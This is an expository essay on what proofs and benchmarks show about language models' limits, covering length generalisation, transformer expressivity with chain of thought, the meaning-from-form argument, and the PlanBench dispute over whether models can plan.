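Other training experiments have produced much better results on longer problems. In the Apple paper *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) studied state space models, which are an alternative to transformers and use a fixed amount of memory however long the input is. They trained one such model, Mamba, to add numbers of up to five digits, and it could then add numbers of up to 1,000 digits.

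The model could use an external memory. At each step it could read a digit, write down part of the answer and move to the next position, so a 1,000-digit sum takes the same small steps as a five-digit one, only more of them. Zhao and colleagues' models were trained on strings of only one length, with nothing to suggest that length could vary.

Malach and colleagues trained the model on detailed demonstrations of the procedure, so their experiment shows that a model can extend a method it was taught, not that it can discover one. They report similar results for multiplication and a logic task, but smaller gains on Tower of Hanoi.

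They also proved that, without such tools, state space models can't solve tasks where the number of possible answers keeps growing. A memory of 10 bits has 1,024 possible states, so it can lead to at most 1,024 different answers. Two three-digit numbers have 1,799 possible sums, so a model with that memory must get some of them wrong. A chain of thought doesn't help, because the model still has to carry everything forward in the same memory. Using a tool only once isn't enough either.

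The proof assumes a fixed-size memory and problems that can grow without limit. Standard transformers don't meet the first condition, because they can access their entire input, which grows as they generate text. Transformers that can access only a fixed distance back do meet it. Even where the proof applies, the limit may affect only very large problems. By the same counting argument, a million bits are enough to distinguish all numbers of about 300,000 digits, so a failure at 20 digits would need another explanation.

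### What a transformer can't do in one pass

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a list describes a thousand swaps. A person can follow the list and remember only where the ball is after each swap. A transformer that has to answer immediately instead processes the whole list in parallel, through a number of layers that stays the same however long the list is.

The cup puzzle is a finite-state problem, in which a system has a fixed number of states (here, the ball's five possible positions) and each item in the input can move it to another. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) describe earlier proofs that a transformer that answers without writing out steps can't solve all such problems at every length, or always tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. They then work out how far written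 steps remove these limits.

| Steps written before answering, for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Not all finite-state problems |
| About log n (around 10 for 1,000 tokens) | At most slightly more, and still not the route problem |
| Proportional to n | All finite-state problems |
| Proportional to n² | The route problem as well |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n |

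In the cup puzzle, the model can write down the ball's position after every swap, so each step depends only on the previous position and the next swap.

These results depend on several assumptions, some of which apply only to the limits and some only to the claims about what written steps make possible.

| Assumption | Needed for | Do deployed models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers without writing any steps | The limits in the first row | Only if the user switches reasoning off or asks for just the answer |
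| Inputs can be of any length, and every answer must be right | The limits | No. Inputs have a maximum length, and a few errors may be acceptable |
| Certain classes of problem really are different, as most theorists believe but nobody has proved | The limits | This concerns mathematics, not the model |
| Numerical precision grows at most with the logarithm of the length | Both | Models use fixed precision, so the limits still apply, but the gains might not |
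| Slightly modified versions of attention and other components | The gains | Usually not |
| The network has ideal parameters | The gains | Not necessarily, because training may not find them |

Other proofs relax some of these conditions. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues showed that a chain of thought also helps transformers with finite precision solve step-by-step problems. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) addresses the last row by proving a result about what transformers can learn, not only what they could do with the right parameters.

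The limits are therefore a good reason to expect trouble when a transformer has to answer a long step-by-step problem without writing out the steps. They don't establish how long the problem has to be, since a network with enough layers could solve every case up to some length. They also give no reason to think that a reasoning model will fail if it can write enough steps.

The proofs don't predict every failure that occurs without written steps. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's errors on the ordering questions disappeared at high reasoning effort, but the proofs don't explain why it did so much worse without reasoning. A transformer could in principle answer those questions in a single pass by using a shortcut, which is to check who never appears behind anyone.

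### Can a model learn meaning from text?

A philosophical argument can also set a limit in principle. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form (the text itself) has no way to learn meaning.

The argument in *Climbing towards NLU* depends on two definitions. The paper uses "language model" for any system trained only to predict strings of text, and "meaning" for the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate by it. If meaning relates language to something outside language, a system that encounters only text has no access to that relation.

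Bowman accepts Bender and Koller's argument under some definitions of meaning but points out that it makes no prediction about tasks done entirely in text. A translation program might use a detailed internal model of the world to interpret every sentence. If it had built that model from text alone, it would still be working without meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, however good its translations were.

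Other researchers have cited the argument as though it were an experimental result. One of Bowman's examples is a 2020 paper by Utama and colleagues, which cites Bender and Koller for a finding that large fine-tuned models succeed by exploiting "biased patterns" in the data instead of understanding language better. This claim about how particular models get their answers may be true, but it needs evidence from those models, such as a drop in accuracy when a researcher removes the patterns.

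Many deployed systems don't fit the argument's definition of a language model either. Some learn from images as well as text, and reasoning models also learn from rewards for correct answers. A defender of the argument could reply that rewarding a correct sum still doesn't connect words to the world. That reply might preserve the conclusion about meaning, but we couldn't use it to predict which sums the model will get wrong.

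## If a later model passes the test, was the original claim wrong?

A new model can pass a test that every earlier model failed, though it can't overturn a sound proof. Whether the original claim was wrong depends on its exact wording and on how the new model passed. A well-documented case is planning, which means finding a series of actions that leads from a starting position to a goal. Since 2022, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University have reported that language models can't plan.

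### One problem in two vocabularies

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests language models on problems used in competitions between planning programs. The best known is Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle that the Apple team also used later. In the *PlanBench* version, a hand holds one block at a time. The model reads the rules, the starting position and the goal, then lists the moves, and a program checks them.

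A model that has read a lot about stacking things might guess a plausible plan without working it out. PlanBench therefore includes versions that replace the names in a problem with misleading words or random strings. A conventional planning program treats the original and renamed versions identically. Here is one problem in ordinary Blocksworld and in "Mystery Blocksworld".

| | Ordinary | Mystery |
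|---|---|---|
| Blocks on other blocks | Blue is on orange | Object b craves object c |
| Blocks on the table | Red, orange, yellow | Planet a, planet c, planet d |
| Blocks with nothing on top | Red, blue, yellow | Province a, province b, province d |
| Hand | Empty | Harmony |
| Goal | Orange is on blue | Object c craves object b |
| Plan | Unstack blue from orange, put down blue, pick up orange, stack orange on blue | Feast b from c, succumb b, attack c, overcome c from b |

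The mystery prompt also states what each action requires and changes, so it contains everything needed to solve the problem.

### The scores before and after o1

The main test has 600 problems, which use three to five blocks and take 2 to 16 moves to solve. With one worked example in the prompt, OpenAI's InstructGPT solved 6.8% of them and GPT-4 solved 34.3%. The group kept testing new models as they came out. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Within about a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported the results below in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, all from prompts without a worked example.

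| Model | Ordinary names | Mystery names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-mini | 57% | 19% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |

The team had also given GPT-4 a key that translated each mystery term back into blocks and hands. A model that could both translate and plan should then have done nearly as well as on the ordinary version, but GPT-4 reached only 10%. This shows that supplying the missing meanings was not enough, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4 had no planning ability, because translating back and forth is an extra demand.

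Valmeekam and colleagues interpreted the results as showing a difference in kind between o1 and earlier models. They described earlier models as "approximate retrievers", which find something similar in what they have learned, and said o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner". Like OpenAI, they treated o1 as a new type of system, which they called a large reasoning model. This let them keep the claim that language models can't plan.

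That classification is defensible if it depends on something other than the score, such as the model's extra training. But a reasoning model is still a language model, and readers of a 2024 paper by Kambhampati and colleagues, whose title begins "LLMs Can't Plan", could reasonably have expected the claim to cover o1. If we reclassify every model that passes, no result can count against the claim.

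### Newer models on harder problems

The strongest evidence since then comes from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which now includes results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains (sets of rules for tasks such as Blocksworld or delivering goods by truck). The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and the planning programs had 30 minutes per problem.

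| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | With random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard planning program | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu depends on the mix of domains. Without Childsnack, where Gemini solved 44 problems and Scorpion Maidu 23, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. It also needs only one ordinary processor and often finishes in seconds. But a model doesn't have to beat the best planning software to show that it can plan, and solving 231 problems with random names is strong evidence against a general claim that language models can't plan.

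*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, disguised Blocksworld more thoroughly. It turned the towers of blocks into a graph (a network of linked points) and the moves into rules for adding and removing links. Google's Gemini 3 Pro still solved large problems in this form. It began to fail when the goal involved about 90 points, and failed consistently above 150.

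Old claims still circulate alongside these results. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) say in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* that language models "perform poorly on classical planning", but they tested planning only on Qwen 2.5-72B, a non-reasoning model from 2024. They also cite PlanBench for the claim that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard problems, although GPT-4 solved 34.3% in that paper.

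Their experiment is more useful than their summary of the field. They took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced a growing share of the names with meaningless ones. Qwen's success rate fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% with all of them replaced. The problems were otherwise unchanged, so the names must have caused the drop.

### Five explanations for a later pass

When a new model passes an old test, at least five explanations are possible, and more than one can be partly true.

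| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The claim was false when its authors made it | The original models pass the same test under fairer conditions |
| The claim was true of those models and has expired | The old models still fail new problems under fair conditions, and the new ones pass |
| The test leaked into training | The new model passes the published problems but fails equally hard new ones |
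| Developers trained the model for this task alone | Success disappears in other domains, at larger sizes or when the task is disguised |
| The claim was about something the test didn't measure | The model passes but fails another test that the claim clearly covers |

For planning, the second explanation fits best. GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 all attempted the same new problems and solved 0, 20 and 205 of them respectively. These problems are much harder than PlanBench's, so GPT-3.5's score of zero doesn't show that it couldn't plan at all. But together with the PlanBench scores, these results are good evidence of real improvement.

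Some evidence also suggests that the original claim was too strong. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 40% of its fully renamed problems, while no model before o1 reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. Qwen's problems may have been easier, since Debnath and colleagues drew them from a pool in which at least half took four moves or fewer and a few took none. But they also prompted Qwen to reason through each change of position, and they used new names that were meaningless rather than misleading. Running Qwen on PlanBench's own mystery problems would show how much the set-up had contributed to the earlier failures.

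Leakage is a reasonable suspicion with a public test, as it was with school maths problems. To check for it, Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview the same problems with newly generated random strings as names, and its score fell from 53% to 37%. They also changed the prompt format, so leaked mystery problems may not have caused the drop. Even 37% is far above earlier models' scores.

New problems rule out memorised answers, but a model might still recognise the type of problem and recall a method for it. Corrêa and colleagues looked for this in Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought. With random names, the model regularly identified four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, and never mentioned the other four. Its total fell by seven problems in each group, from 104 to 97 where it recognised the domain and from 141 to 134 where it didn't. If recognition explained its success, its score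 should have fallen less in the domains it recognised.

This helps but is not conclusive, because a model can recognise a domain without writing it down. According to the DeepMind paper, Google's public interface also provides only summaries of Gemini's thinking.

Training a model for the task alone is easy. Anyone can generate Blocksworld problems and check the answers automatically, and *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) used the PlanBench group's software to make 3,035 training problems. *ACPBench* (2024) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a set of planning questions, did about as well on them as large models did.

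However, narrow training on Blocksworld can't explain o1-preview's result. In a follow-up paper, *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that the model also solved 94% of 200 problems about moving packages by truck and plane, and 52% when they replaced the names. Developers may well have trained later models on many kinds of planning problem. If a model trained this way can solve new problems in unfamiliar domains, the training taught it to plan and is no reason to discount the pass.

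The remaining possibility is that passing a Blocksworld test isn't what the critics meant by planning. PlanBench treats planning as several skills. GPT-4 produced a valid plan for 34.3% of problems but correctly judged 58.6% of proposed plans, including the reason when a plan was faulty. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) also reports evidence of two distinct planning abilities, from a test with 1,040 questions of eight kinds. A critic can fairly say that a high score on one skill doesn't show that a model has the others, but a low score doesn't rule them out either.

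### Does the method have to be human?

A critic can also accept the score but object to how the model got it. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a model which matches human performance by a different method must lack real competence. They argue that the method should be judged by whether it is general and flexible, however strange it would look to a person.

One objection is that method sometimes matters, because the table of memorised sums in Millière and Rathkopf's addition example can't add. They agree that it can't, but only because it fails on new sums, not because it works differently from a person.

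Five blocks have only 501 possible arrangements, so a table with about 251,000 entries would cover every pair of starting and finishing positions. Passing a five-block test therefore doesn't by itself rule out a lookup table. Twenty blocks have over 300 billion billion arrangements, which no table could cover, so solving new problems of that size requires a method of some kind.

Gemini's method appears to be quite simple. Corrêa and colleagues found that in Blocksworld it often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. The DeepMind researchers made this approach less efficient by hiding two of the needed blocks in each starting tower. Gemini 3 Pro still solved about 58% of the problems, as it had with one per tower, but the share of problems for which it found the shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. (These figures also undercut the paper's statement that the model's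 plans are almost always as short as possible.)

Putting everything on the table works for any number of blocks, and a sensible person might do it too, so a model that uses this method has a real ability to solve Blocksworld problems. It is weaker evidence that the model can plan by searching through alternatives, because the method never leads to a dead end. Sokoban, a puzzle in which a badly pushed box can get stuck for good, tests that better. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

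It would be unfair to call the PlanBench group's main argument chauvinist. The group predicted that a model relying on familiar words would fail when the words changed, and the models before o1 did. It didn't dismiss their successes merely because people don't plan by retrieval. The argument would become chauvinist if someone still dismissed a model's success as "retrieval" even though it solved new, renamed problems of any size.

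Looking inside the network could provide more direct evidence. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) trains a small model on Blocksworld and examines whether it has also learned the domain's rules. Millière and Rathkopf warn that a meaningful pattern inside a network can play little part in its answers. Researchers would therefore need to alter the model's internal record of, say, which block is on top, and see whether its plan changes to match.

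### When every model passes

A test is saturated once the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) examined 52 tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their models. On 27 of them, at least one model from these companies had scored 80% or more. Of the other 25 tests, 15 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. The companies also tended to stop reporting results on a test once their models did well on it.

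Deveci and Ataman suspect that models often get better at particular tests and not at reasoning in general, because scores drop when a harder test comes out. But we would expect scores to drop on a harder test even if the models had improved at reasoning in general. Researchers also have little reason to publish a new test that current models already pass. The fact that there is always some test that models fail is therefore poor evidence that their progress isn't real.

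### A sharper test or moved goalposts?

After o1-preview scored 98%, Valmeekam and colleagues raised four further issues: larger problems, problems with no solution, cost, and the lack of any guarantee that a plan is correct. Critics of a claim often accuse its defenders of "moving the goalposts", or changing the standard after someone has met it. That accusation fits some of these issues better than others.

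Using larger problems is a fair way to sharpen the test, because they test the same ability and the group had always described PlanBench as extensible. On 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 moves, o1-preview solved only 23.6%. A constant error rate per move can't explain the drop. Even if all the original problems had taken two moves, a 97.8% success rate on them would imply about 64% on plans of 40 moves, the longest in the new set. However, the team noticed that this early version seemed to limit its reasoning tokens, so it may not have had enough to finish the larger problems.

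Recognising that a problem has no solution is a related but separate skill. o1-preview did so in 27 of 100 cases, gave an empty plan in 19 and an impossible plan in 54. The prompt told it to find a plan and "not provide anything else", so some of the empty plans may have been attempts to follow that instruction. The instruction explains the 54 impossible plans less well. They support a new claim, that o1-preview couldn't reliably spot impossible goals, but they don't support the original one.

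Cost and guarantees of correctness are separate issues. A hundred problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4, while a planning program solved each one correctly in a fraction of a second for almost nothing. That is a good reason to use the planning program, but it doesn't show that o1-preview can't plan, since a person who plans slowly and makes mistakes can still plan. The paper mostly presents cost and guarantees as questions to settle before using such a model, which is reasonable. Citing them as reasons why the model still "can't plan" would be moving the goalposts.

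These disputes would be much shorter if critics said in advance what result would change their minds. PlanBench's creators called it a "marker of progress" but set no score at which they would withdraw their claim. They could have written, for example, "We claim that no language model, including any trained to reason, can plan without tools. We will withdraw the claim if one solves at least half of 200 new problems with random names, in three domains, with plans of 20 to 40 moves."

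A commitment like this settles whether the original claim failed. The critic can still propose a harder test afterwards, but as the test of a new claim with a new date. The original statement should also include any exceptions. For example, the critic could say that a pass won't count if the model does much worse on a second set of unpublished problems.

The models' defenders should make the same kind of commitment. Someone who expects the next model to plan well should say what score would show that it doesn't.

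Researchers can hold themselves to such a rule. Debnath and colleagues built a system called ARC to predict how hard a planning problem is. Before training it, they decided that it would count as useful only if it beat the best simpler method in every comparison, by more than the variation between training runs. ARC scored 0.40 on average, where 1 is a perfect ranking of the problems, while a decades-old formula scored 0.93, so they reported that ARC had failed. Without the rule, they could have pointed to a later experiment in which ARC did better than two simpler methods at deciding which problems to give to a language model.
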